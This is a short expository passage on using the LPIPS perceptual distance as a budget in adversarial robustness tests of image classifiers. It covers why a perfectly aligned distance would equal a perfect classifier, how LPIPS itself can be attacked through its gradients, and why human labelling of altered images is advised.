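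Tramèr and colleagues say a distance is aligned with human labels if every image is closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. Anyone with such a distance could classify a new photograph perfectly by comparing it with one labelled example of each class and choosing the class of the nearest example. Building such a distance is therefore as hard as building a perfect classifier. LPIPS can still improve on L2 without meeting this standard.

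LPIPS can also be attacked, because a neural network computes it. An attacker can use its gradients to search for a visible change with a small LPIPS distance, or an invisible change with a large one. Visible changes with small distances are the greater problem in a robustness test with an LPIPS budget, because the attack can exploit errors in the distance as well as errors in the classifier. Some of the images it finds may no longer show their original class, as happened with L∞ on CIFAR-10. This is less of a concern in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, which used LPIPS only to compare gradients and did not search for images that exploit its errors.

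Training with a perceptual distance did not help against the semantic changes in Hsiung and colleagues' test. A perceptual budget is also less practical than a pixel norm in one respect, because the measured distance depends on which network computes it. Testers who use a perceptual budget should have people label a sample of the altered images to check that the original class is still visible.
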